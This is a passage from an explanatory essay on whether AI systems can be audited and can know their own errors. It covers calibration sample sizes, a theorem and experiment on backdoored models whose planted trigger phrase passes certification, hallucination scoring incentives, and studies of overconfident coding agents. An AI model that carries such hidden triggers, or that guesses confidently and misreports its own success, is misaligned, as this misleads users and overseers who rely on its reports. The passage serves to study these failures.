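Measuring a calibration error is harder than noticing one. A system usually gives many different confidence levels, and it may be overconfident at some and underconfident at others, so the tester has to sort the cases into bins. Let *L* be the fastest rate at which the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. With *B* equal bins, the gap can vary by up to *L*/*B* within a bin, and wide bins hide this variation. Each bin contains about *m*/*B* cases, so chance moves its measured gap by about √(ε*B*/*m*), and narrow bins are noisy. The best choice makes the two errors equal:

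$$\frac{L}{B}=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon B}{m}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{error}\approx\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Reducing this error to δ takes about *L*ε/δ³ cases. Wang proves that no other method can do much better with randomly drawn cases, at least when most confidence scores lie near the system's true accuracy. The table gives rough numbers for *L* = 1.

| Error rate | Cases before a doubled error rate begins to show | Cases to measure calibration error to within the error rate |
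|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Wang's conclusion that better models are harder to audit holds if testers demand more precision as the error rate falls, which makes sense when each error is serious. If they always measure the calibration error to within one percentage point, a more accurate system takes less testing, because *L*ε/δ³ gets smaller as ε does.

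Existing tests are often too small to support the claims people base on them. MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, can measure a typical model's accuracy to within 0.6 percentage points but its calibration error only to within two or three. Wang also points out that the best-known calibration result in deep learning, the error of about 1% that Guo and colleagues reported after temperature scaling, is smaller than their test could reliably measure. The drop from 16.5% is still far too large to be noise.

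Wang argues that the number of cases needed to check a system can grow exponentially with its number of steps, because the values of *L* for the steps may multiply. Ten steps with *L* = 2 would then need 1,024 times as many cases as a system with *L* = 1. But the product is only an upper limit on how fast the gap can change for the whole chain, so a long chain may need fewer cases than this.

### A system that must always answer

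The two worlds in the hospital example differ in facts about patients. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) presents a result about questions whose right answers follow from the questions by arithmetic alone. Even on these questions, a system that always answers cannot avoid errors or reliably detect them.

In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 unit from two treatments, X and Y, which deliver *a* and *b* units per second. The goal is to choose how long to give each treatment so that the total time is as short as possible. If *a* is 1/10 and *b* is 1/2, the patient should have only Y, for 2 seconds. The right choice is always to use only the faster treatment, or any split if the two are equally fast.

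The difficulty is that a question can give each rate as a computer program that prints approximations to it, as precise as anyone asks for. Many programs describe the number 1/2, some in very roundabout ways, so each problem has many equivalent wordings. A system reasons consistently, in this sense, if being right on one wording means being right on all of them.

Part I of the theorem is that some system answers every problem correctly if each problem comes in only one wording. The system can read both rates to more and more digits until one is clearly larger. This process would never end if the rates were equal, but the collections of problems in the theorem contain only one such tie, and the designers can store the answer to its single wording.

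By Part II, a system that answers every wording must be wrong on infinitely many. A simplified version of the trick sets *a* to 1/2 and describes *b* with a program that contains the system's own code. The program prints 0.5 while it simulates the system working on this same question. Once the simulated system answers, the program changes the later digits, making *b* slightly larger than 1/2 if the answer was X, so that only Y is right, and slightly smaller if the answer was Y. The system has to answer eventually, and either answer is wrong.

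This resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) uses Turing's result to prove that no general procedure can decide whether a proposed learning model can learn. The paradox is more surprising because its problems can be solved when each is worded in only one way, and Bastounis and colleagues show that they are easier than Turing's problem.

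According to Part III, detecting the system's errors is harder than solving the problems. Suppose the system recommends X, and a perfectly reliable source tells a checking program that Y is a right answer, which solves the original problem. The checker must still decide whether X is also right. X is right if the rates are exactly equal and wrong if *b* is larger by a trillionth, and no program can always tell which is the case. Any checker that always gives a verdict is therefore wrong infinitely often. Letting the checker toss coins doesn't help. If it were right with a probability above one half on every question, an ordinary program could work through the possible tosses and add up the probabilities until one verdict passed one half. That program would always be right, which is impossible.

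Part IV is that a system may give a right answer that no system can explain, meaning prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. For example, suppose the program for *b* prints the digits of 0.5 while it searches for a proof that some particular answer to the question is right. If it finds one, it changes the later digits to make that answer wrong. If the axioms prove only truths, the program will never find such a proof. It will then print 0.5 forever, so the rates will be equal and every split will be right, but no system can prove from the axioms that any particular split is right.

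Part V shows that a system can be correct whenever it answers, explain every answer and still be useful, provided it may say "I don't know". The system takes a question and a time limit and compares the rates digit by digit. If the digits show before time runs out that one rate is larger, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise it says that it doesn't know. Given long enough, it solves every question except ties, which have no single right answer. It needs the time limit because no system can separate in advance the questions it would eventually solve from those it never would.

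A pocket calculator can compare dose rates written as ordinary decimals, and nobody writes them as programs that simulate the hospital's software. In MATLAB code, the shortest question that the proof guarantees a system will fail is about 3,300 characters longer than the system's own code for arithmetic. The theorem gives no reason to think that such questions are common. Bastounis and colleagues also conclude that a human-level AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. That holds for a guarantee on every possible question, but a checker could still be right about 95% of the questions people ask. In practice, requiring an answer every time removes the option of declining to answer, which is the one option that made a reliable system possible.

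### Faults that no test case triggers

Suppose the hospital does have outside answers for thousands of test scans, so it can measure accuracy, calibration and coverage. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that two models can match on all of these measures even though one model is badly compromised. Their theorem covers every measure that depends only on the test inputs, the right answers and the model's outputs.

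The proof uses a feature *v* that is zero in every test case, such as a mark that only one make of scanner prints on its images. If the sound model gives an input *x* the score *s*(*x*), the compromised model gives it

$$s'(x)=s(x)+W\,v(x)$$

The feature *v* is zero in the test cases, so the two models give identical outputs and no measure of those outputs can separate them. In use, *v* is sometimes 1, and the flawed model's large weight *W* then overrides everything else in the image. In a simulation with *W* = 8, both models were 82% accurate in testing. After the researchers switched the feature on, the sound model stayed at 82% and the flawed one fell to 41%. The problem remains even if the test cases contain a very faint trace of the feature, because the trace changes the measures only slightly.

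Two models that agree on every tested input can obviously disagree elsewhere, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did by accident. The theorem makes this exact and shows that better statistics on the same test cases cannot fix it. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that a certificate must also cover how the model reaches its outputs. They define a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions in which both the predictions and the explanations are acceptable. The conditions include how far the inputs have drifted, how much training data there was, whether anyone has tampered with the data and how limited the hardware is. An explanation here is a profile of how strongly each feature of the input affects the output. With *S* for the distance between the current profile and a reference profile, the envelope in their main experiments is

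$$\{\,\text{conditions}:\ \text{coverage}\ge 0.88\ \text{ and }\ S\le 0.20\,\}$$

where coverage is the share of conformal prediction sets that contain the right answer.

They tested this on 30,066 Telegram messages about the war in Ukraine, using a simple model that predicted which would be widely forwarded. A model trained on 2,400 messages from January had coverage of 93% in January and 82% in May, while its explanation profile stayed within the limit. With only 300 training messages, coverage in January was an acceptable 91%, but *S* was 0.33. The researchers conclude that each half of the certificate detects failures the other misses. For drift, this result follows partly from the test's design, because the profile came from weights that were fixed in January, so *S* has the same value every month and could not have registered the change.

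In another experiment, they planted a rare phrase in some of the widely forwarded training messages, so that the model learned to treat it as a sign of popularity. When 80% of those messages contained the phrase, adding it to an unpopular message made the model classify the message as popular 88% of the time. Coverage stayed at 90%, and accuracy on test messages with the same planted phrase rose from 73% to 89%. *S* rose from 0.10 to 0.18, still below the limit of 0.20, so the model would have passed certification. A similar attack on a small language model succeeded almost every time, and the explanation check missed it completely because none of the texts the researchers used for the check contained the phrase. Looking inside a model, like looking at its outputs, can therefore miss a flaw that the chosen examples don't expose.

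### Whether inside access helps

Wang proves that access to a model's weights, training data and training logs barely reduces the number of outside answers needed to check its calibration, unless that access limits the forms the miscalibration can take, for example by showing that adjusting a single temperature would correct it. This is compatible with the advice to inspect a model's structure, because the two theorems leave different things unknown. Wang's theorem concerns how often a known model is right, while the separation theorem concerns which model produced a known set of test results. A hospital that reads the weights might discover that its classifier responds to the scanner's mark, but it still needs confirmed diagnoses to find out whether 90% confidence on the new scanner means 90% accuracy.

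Even for hidden faults, the case for inspection is weaker than the separation theorem suggests. The theorem compares each model's explanation with a reference profile taken from the sound model. Someone who has only the compromised model sees a large weight on a rare feature, which could equally be a correct response to a rare symptom. Deciding which it is requires medical knowledge from outside the model. A tester can also find the fault from the model's outputs alone, by adding the mark to ordinary scans and seeing the diagnoses change. The theorem excludes this test because it covers only evidence from the original test cases. Finding the fault requires either inspecting the model or testing it on unusual inputs, and both depend on someone thinking of the right feature.

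### Ordinary inputs and a few outside answers

All three theorems concern worst cases, and results can be much better in ordinary ones. When Wang tested three language models on MMLU, answers with higher confidence were more often right, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. This is compatible with the two-worlds proof, which is about calibration rather than discrimination. But without outside answers, nobody could have known that the models' confidence was informative, because the models would have produced the same outputs in a world where the low-confidence answers were the right ones.

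Shakhovska and colleagues' monitor uses no outside answers after training, only signals such as how unsure the model is about new inputs. On the Telegram messages, the model's error rate rose from 13% in January to 35% in May, and the monitor's readings rose too, with a rank correlation of 0.60 over the five months. On Reddit posts about climate, the rank correlation over five years was 0.90. When the system answered only the 70% of Telegram messages that looked safest, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. However, the monitor's reading for Telegram peaked at 0.247 in March and was 0.242 in both April and May, while the error rate rose another seven percentage points, so anyone relying on the monitor alone would have thought the model had stopped getting worse.

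A modest number of outside answers can settle questions that no amount of internal checking could, and fewer are needed if the tester chooses which cases to check. Wang calculates that a tester who picks cases by confidence level needs about ε/δ² of them to measure calibration error, which cuts the million in the table to about a thousand. The proof is loose because it assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy cannot stay near zero over a wide range of confidence levels. In practice, though, 2,000 chosen MMLU questions were enough to measure the calibration error of each of the three models to within about one percentage point.

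Large failures take even fewer confirmed cases to find. If the hospital picks 20 of its 1,000 new scans at random and has doctors confirm the diagnoses, it can expect about 18 to be right if the system is calibrated and 10 if its accuracy has dropped to 50%. Judging the system calibrated when 15 or more are right gives the correct answer about 98% of the time. An autonomous system with access to an independent source could run the same check on itself whenever its situation changed, and would usually detect a drop this large within 20 cases. It would almost never detect a rise in its error rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 this way.

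## What language models know about their own errors

By 2022, language models could partly predict which questions they would get right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. Larger models did this fairly well, and did better when they could see several of their own attempts. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, before attempting a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. This worked well on familiar tasks and partly carried over to new ones, though the probabilities there were poorly calibrated.

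Those results did not show what the models had learned. A model might identify topics on which it usually does well, or it might detect its uncertainty among the possible answers. Both would lead to similar predictions on familiar questions.

### Ten models that predicted their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found a way to tell the two apart. They gave ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to choose an option at once, without writing out any reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the correct option. Its consistency was how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

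$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *M* is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model assigns every option the same probability and 1 if it assigns all the probability to one option.

The researchers then trained each model to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. They made small adjustments to the network and added a simple read-out at its last layer, penalising the squared gap between the read-out and the true accuracy. They tested the models on whole topics kept out of training. In medicine, for instance, the models trained on 18 categories, including surgery and pharmacology, and were tested on physiology, the eyes and the skin.

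Before training, the percentages the models stated had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on the withheld topics, and it improved for every model on every set of questions. However, the comparison with consistency suggests that the models were not learning to detect their own errors.

On the medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), probably because the withheld arithmetic questions were similar to the training questions. The withheld questions involved multiplication by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on one-digit addition and harder multiplication. The medical topics, such as skin disease and surgery, have much less in common with each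 other.

Yax and colleagues checked this explanation by testing every model on every set of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but their consistency on the other subjects. When models were trained on medicine or academic subjects, their predictions tracked consistency everywhere, even on arithmetic, so the difference can't be explained by arithmetic being easy to self-assess. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like those in training.

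The two signals also appeared at different times, with the models picking up consistency early in training. Later they learned almost perfectly how accurate they were on each training question, but on academic and medical subjects this did not help with the withheld topics. Yax and colleagues compare the later skill to that of an observer who has watched someone take many tests and knows their strong subjects. Such an observer can predict fairly well how the person will do on the next arithmetic question, but has little basis for predicting how they will do in a subject the observer has never seen them attempt.

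### Why a consistent error goes unnoticed

Suppose a question about the capital of Australia has four options, and a model gives Canberra 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88. If it gives Sydney 97% instead, its consistency stays at 0.88, but its accuracy drops from 0.97 to 0.01. A prediction that depends only on consistency is the same in both cases.

At best, such a prediction matches how often concentrated answers are right. If 90% of them are right, the model should give each one 90% confidence. Like system A, it will then be calibrated on those questions but unable to identify which 10% of its answers are wrong. Asking the model again won't help, because it will usually give the same answer.

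This matches what Yax and colleagues found in medicine. Qwen3.5-9B predicted a high chance of being correct on questions it reliably got right, but also on many it reliably got wrong. Its predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options. If it had learned to recognise the questions it reliably got wrong, it would have predicted close to zero for them.

Language models are trained on text that contains many false statements, so a model can be as confident in a false statement as in a true one. Yax and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to detect such errors on its own. People may have the same difficulty. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they had seen tracked the consistency of their responses more closely than their accuracy.

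Yax and colleagues also suggest that no system with finite memory can know perfectly what it does and doesn't know, because it would need to store a full description of that knowledge, and the description would have to cover itself as well. The argument is reasonable, but much coarser self-knowledge would still be useful and would take up little memory. For example, a model could store the fact that it gets 60% of questions about skin disease right.

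The study has considerable limits. It used compressed versions of models that were already small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Its multiple-choice format also hides some errors and exposes others, because the model only has to pick from a list. Most importantly, the models could not reason before answering. A model that works through a problem may find a contradiction and become less sure of a wrong answer it would otherwise have given confidently. The correlations may therefore differ for the leading models of late 2026.

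The rise from 0.04 to 0.73 also exaggerates what training added. The first figure comes from percentages that the models wrote as text, and the second from a read-out attached to the network. Some of the models were chatbots that received plain text without the usual chat formatting, which may have made their stated percentages worse. The models may have contained much of the information before training.

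### A signal for familiar names

Anthropic researchers found one such piece of information in 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces what determines whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in a network's internal numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts, and for how these features affect one another.

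This model declines to answer by default. A group of features that leads to "I can't answer" is active whenever a user asks something. If the question contains a name the model recognises, another group of features, for known entities, suppresses the first. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but answers that it doesn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up.

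The researchers then switched on the known-entity features during the question about Batkin, and the model claimed that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affect whether the model answers.

The signal can also be wrong without any interference. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model did not have the answer. A model that recognises a person can often say what sport they play, but is much less likely to name their publications correctly.

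The method recovers only part of what the network computes, and it was applied to only one model, but the finding still helps explain a common pattern of errors. A model may avoid guessing about obscure people but guess wrongly about moderately famous ones, because a familiar name can make it answer even when it lacks the facts. Familiarity, like consistency, usually goes with being right, but a system that relies on it will also trust wrong answers about familiar subjects.

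### The reward for guessing

A model may also have good information about its errors and answer anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and testing reward this. Their argument covers where false statements come from and why they persist.

Language models first learn to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern that would help predict them. Someone's date of birth, for example, can't be worked out from their name. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved that a model with well-calibrated probabilities over text must invent facts of this sort at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others the text never mentions, and a calibrated model has to leave some probability for those.

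Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It can expect 720 right answers if it guesses and 600 if it declines, so a test that counts only right answers favours guessing. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model could expect to score 720 − 280 = 440 by guessing and would still score 600 by declining.

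Many prominent tests give no credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Kalai and colleagues think that adding new tests for hallucination won't solve the problem while developers still compete on the old ones. They want the existing tests to be scored differently.

The argument explains why a model that assesses itself well might show no sign of it, but it isn't evidence that any particular model does assess itself well. Better scoring also can't help a model decline the questions it confidently gets wrong. Developers can resist the incentive to guess, and some have released models that rarely do.

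### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its page *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers}+\text{partial answers}+\text{questions declined}}$$

The rate is calculated over the questions that the model did not get right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of its answers were wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

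In late October 2026, the rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. In mid-November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had rates of 59% and 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

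These differences don't follow overall ability. On the firm's index of nine tests, Carbon scored 60 in November and Opus 5.5 scored 59, yet Opus was more than four times as likely to give a wrong answer when it did not give the right one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra but guessed more often.

The table shows approximate results for four models. The figures marked with an asterisk and those in the last column are calculated from the published ones. The last column subtracts nine points instead of one for each wrong answer. With that penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

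| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at −9 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2%* | 4% | 46 | 29* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5%* | 11% | 54 | 17* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 | −91* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12%* | 57%* | 67 | −29* |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, has the highest accuracy and the highest net score. It gets so many questions right that it makes fewer errors than Opus 5.5, even though it gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right (about 51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). Fable is the best choice for someone who can tolerate a few errors. If one error cancels nine right answers, the least accurate model in the table is the best one, assuming the models answer as they did in the test. A model told about the larger penalty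 might decline more often.

A low rate isn't proof of good self-assessment, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest rates on the firm's page, at 8%, possibly because it declines most questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, 4%, at a medium effort setting, so how often a model guesses can depend on how it is run.

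Carbon and Opus 5.5 could have equally good information about their errors and differ only in their confidence threshold for answering. Ignoring partial answers, Carbon answered about 63% of the questions and Opus about 83%. Of that 20-point difference, about 7 points were right answers and 13 were wrong ones. A lower threshold for Opus could produce this pattern. To find out whether one model has better self-assessment, testers would need each model's confidence on every question, so that they could compare error rates when both models answer the same share of questions.

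The spread between similar models therefore shows only that ability doesn't determine whether a model will decline when it should, so a buyer can't infer this from how able the model is. These figures can't show whether the information inside the models differs as much as their behaviour.

The rate is also a flawed target for developers because it can rise when a model gives more right answers and no more wrong ones. Suppose Fable correctly answers one question in a hundred that it used to decline. Its accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, but its rate also rises, from 12 in 21 (57%) to 12 in 20 (60%). Since October 2026, the rate has counted for 5% of the firm's overall index and accuracy on the same questions for 10% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which is a small step towards the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. With those weights, Fable's index score would go down slightly. The net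 score doesn't have this problem, because a new right answer always raises it.

Models have nonetheless improved a good deal. When Artificial Analysis launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to its announcement of *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The leading models' net scores are now far above zero, even though the firm has removed the questions that had become too easy.

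### Training for honest confidence

Guessing can fall quickly, as it did in OpenAI's models. On the older version of the test, the hallucination rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that accuracy did not fall. A model that declined questions at random would lose right answers along with wrong ones, so GPT-6 Astra probably declined mainly where it would have been wrong. However, it was also a newer model, and new knowledge could have made up for some lost answers.

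Published research gives a clearer view of one training method. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had models give an answer together with a confidence *q*, and used the reward

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards being right, and the second is the penalty from the Brier score. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

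$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its true chance of being right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. A model with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.64 if it states 80% confidence and 0.60 if it states 100%. If the reward depended only on the answer, the model would average 0.80 whatever confidence it stated, so training would give it no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

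Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, on both the kinds of question used in training and other kinds. Ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, made calibration worse. Unlike the models Yax and colleagues studied, these models could reason about their uncertainty before stating it.

The two studies are compatible because a model's calibration can improve on a new subject without the model recognising the mistakes it makes consistently. The model may have become less confident overall, or it may have learned to report its uncertainty accurately. Training seems to transfer best when success on the new test depends on detecting uncertainty. Yax and colleagues found that training carried over only to closely related questions when success depended on identifying which confident answers were wrong. Similarly, the classifier that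 Alves and Vermeersch trained on a language model's last layer was much worse at identifying errors on questions from a second source.

This is a reason for developers to train a model's confidence on the topics it will be used for, with answers from outside the model. General training in honesty about uncertainty also helps, but it can't replace those answers.

### Inner states or cues of difficulty

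A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models have any access to their own states. Questions about obscure people and multiplications of long numbers look hard to everyone. A model could learn which kinds of question tend to produce wrong answers and predict its errors from the wording alone, as a teacher can guess which exam questions a class will get wrong.

This explains the accuracy signal that Yax and colleagues found on topics close to the training topics, which they describe as the knowledge of an outside observer. It explains the consistency signal less well. The cues that make arithmetic hard, such as the number of digits, don't help predict which questions about skin disease a model will answer inconsistently. Yet models trained only on arithmetic still tracked their own consistency when tested on medicine. A measure of how undecided the network is would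 carry over to any subject in this way.

To check whether the read-out simply copied the answer probabilities, which the network computes from its last layer, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a read-out halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy on the withheld topics fell from 0.73 to 0.55. For Qwen3.5-9B on medicine, the read-out still followed consistency (0.88) better than accuracy (0.76). On arithmetic, where it had earlier followed accuracy better, it no longer did (0.86 for accuracy and 0.88 for consistency). Information about how much the model's answers will vary is apparently available well before it produces one.

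Yax and colleagues trained each model only on its own accuracy. They did not check whether a different model, given the same questions and results, could have predicted that accuracy equally well. The models may therefore have relied on some cue of difficulty common to all subjects.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can, though they studied behaviour in general rather than errors. They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations and trained a second model to predict the first one's responses from the same data. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information the data did not contain. The researchers found this advantage on simple tasks but could not produce it on more complex ones.

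A result from Kadavath and colleagues also counts against the explanation that models rely on surface cues. A model's estimate of the probability that it knew an answer rose when the researchers supplied relevant source material or a hint. The question was the same, so its apparent difficulty can't explain the change. However, the presence of a relevant document could itself be a fairly obvious cue.

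The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, though nothing in the text it had read pointed to it. The model therefore has some access to its internal states, but such unreliable detection is a weak basis for deciding whether to act.

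Language models probably have some access to how strongly they favor one answer over others, in addition to what they have learned about which topics tend to produce errors. This helps users with many errors, because a model that doesn't strongly favor any answer can report that. But if a model strongly favors Sydney as the capital of Australia, a more accurate report of that preference would not reveal the mistake.

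## Whether agents can tell that they are failing

A language model answering a question assesses a single output, but an agent repairing a program has to judge whether a series of outputs, each depending on the ones before, will together achieve the goal. It can misjudge this even if its confidence in each step is well calibrated.

### Errors over a hundred steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step task if its errors are independent and it never repairs one. With the same overall error rate, it completes more tasks if its errors are concentrated in some tasks. For example, if it makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half, it still gets 99% of steps right overall but completes about 57% of its tasks.

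Small errors in confidence compound too. If an agent gives each step 99.9% confidence when the true figure is 99%, it is off by less than one percentage point per step, and most tests would class it as well calibrated. But on a task with 100 independent steps that must all succeed, it will expect to finish about 90% of the time and will actually finish about 37% of the time.

Repairs change the arithmetic a great deal. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, *r* the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, and *b* the chance that its checking spoils a step that was right. Over *n* steps,

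$$P(\text{success})=\bigl[1-\varepsilon(1-r)-(1-\varepsilon)\,b\bigr]^{n}$$

Suppose ε is 1% and the agent never spoils a correct step when checking its work. An agent that repairs half its errors then completes the 100-step task 61% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten completes it 90% of the time. If the second agent also spoils 1% of its correct steps, its completion rate falls to 33%, which is worse than if it never checked. Correct steps are 99 times as common as errors, so even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit of checking, as it did for clinicians who overrode a formula too often.

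An agent could instead check its work only at the end and start again after a failure. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. But the agent has to recognise which attempt succeeded and be able to undo the others.

Recognising success is harder for an agent than for a model answering factual questions, because the agent's actions change the situation. An agent that renames a function changes the program its next step depends on, whereas Canberra remains the capital of Australia whatever a model answers. The agent also can't have learned the outcome of its action in training, so it has to check whether the program now runs or the cup is now on the table. Even if it remembers giving the right command, the command may have failed.

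### Software agents before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked software agents to estimate their chance of success at different points in a task. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where each task requires changing an existing program, on average 107 lines across four files. Three models attempted the tasks, and tests determined whether each change, or "patch", worked.

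A separate copy of the same model made each estimate. Before the work began, one copy saw the task description and the program. Others saw the unfinished work a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Afterwards, one copy reviewed the finished patch, and another reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs first. The copies could read the program but not run the tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
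|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before starting | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro completed 22% of the tasks, but the average chance of success estimated in its reviews was 77%. All three models were overconfident at every point in the table. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so someone who accepted every patch with a confident review would have accepted many that did not work.

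For all three models, forecasts made before starting a task separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as finding the exact name of a setting. The patch failed, but it looked tidy, and the reviewer had estimated an 82% chance that it was correct.

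The advantage of forecasts could easily be due to chance. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 for forecasts and 0.42 to 0.67 for reviews. If the two methods were equally good, forecasts would score higher for all three models about one time in eight, and perhaps more often because the models shared tasks. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch did not help noticeably.

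Agents usually became less confident of success as they worked, but the drop did little to predict whether they would succeed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed. Stopping an agent when its confidence fell would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

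Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In a task about a library catalogue, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line patch was correct. The bug-seeking reviewer noticed that a later part of the program would drop the new field and estimated 25%. The patch failed. Bug-seeking reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

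Part of the improvement came from lower confidence across all tasks. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on tasks that succeeded and 12 on tasks that failed, so the bug search gave no better indication of which patches to reject. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates using known outcomes reduced calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that their searches found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

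Newer models may be less overconfident simply because they are better at the work. An agent that gives every task a 75% chance of success becomes calibrated once it completes 75% of them, but like system A's, its estimates would still not distinguish the tasks it failed from the ones it completed.

### Agents in a simulated house

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models control a body in simulated indoor scenes. Each model attempted the same 100 tasks, which included eating some bread and then lying down, and mopping up a stain and then sitting down. At every turn, the model received an image from the body's viewpoint and text describing its own state and the visible objects, then chose an action.

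In about half of the 800 runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the body drop an object or turning the lights back on. It gave no error message, so the agent had to notice the interference from what it saw next.

Each model listed the requirements it expected to meet before starting the task, and the ones it had met after finishing. A list counted as right only if it exactly matched the requirements the model actually met, so a model that correctly reported its own failure was right. The model's confidence was its estimate of the chance that its list was right. All eight models' lists were more accurate after the task than before it, and the table compares the models' confidence in those lists.

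| Model | AUROC, forecast | AUROC, afterwards | Calibration error, forecast | Calibration error, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
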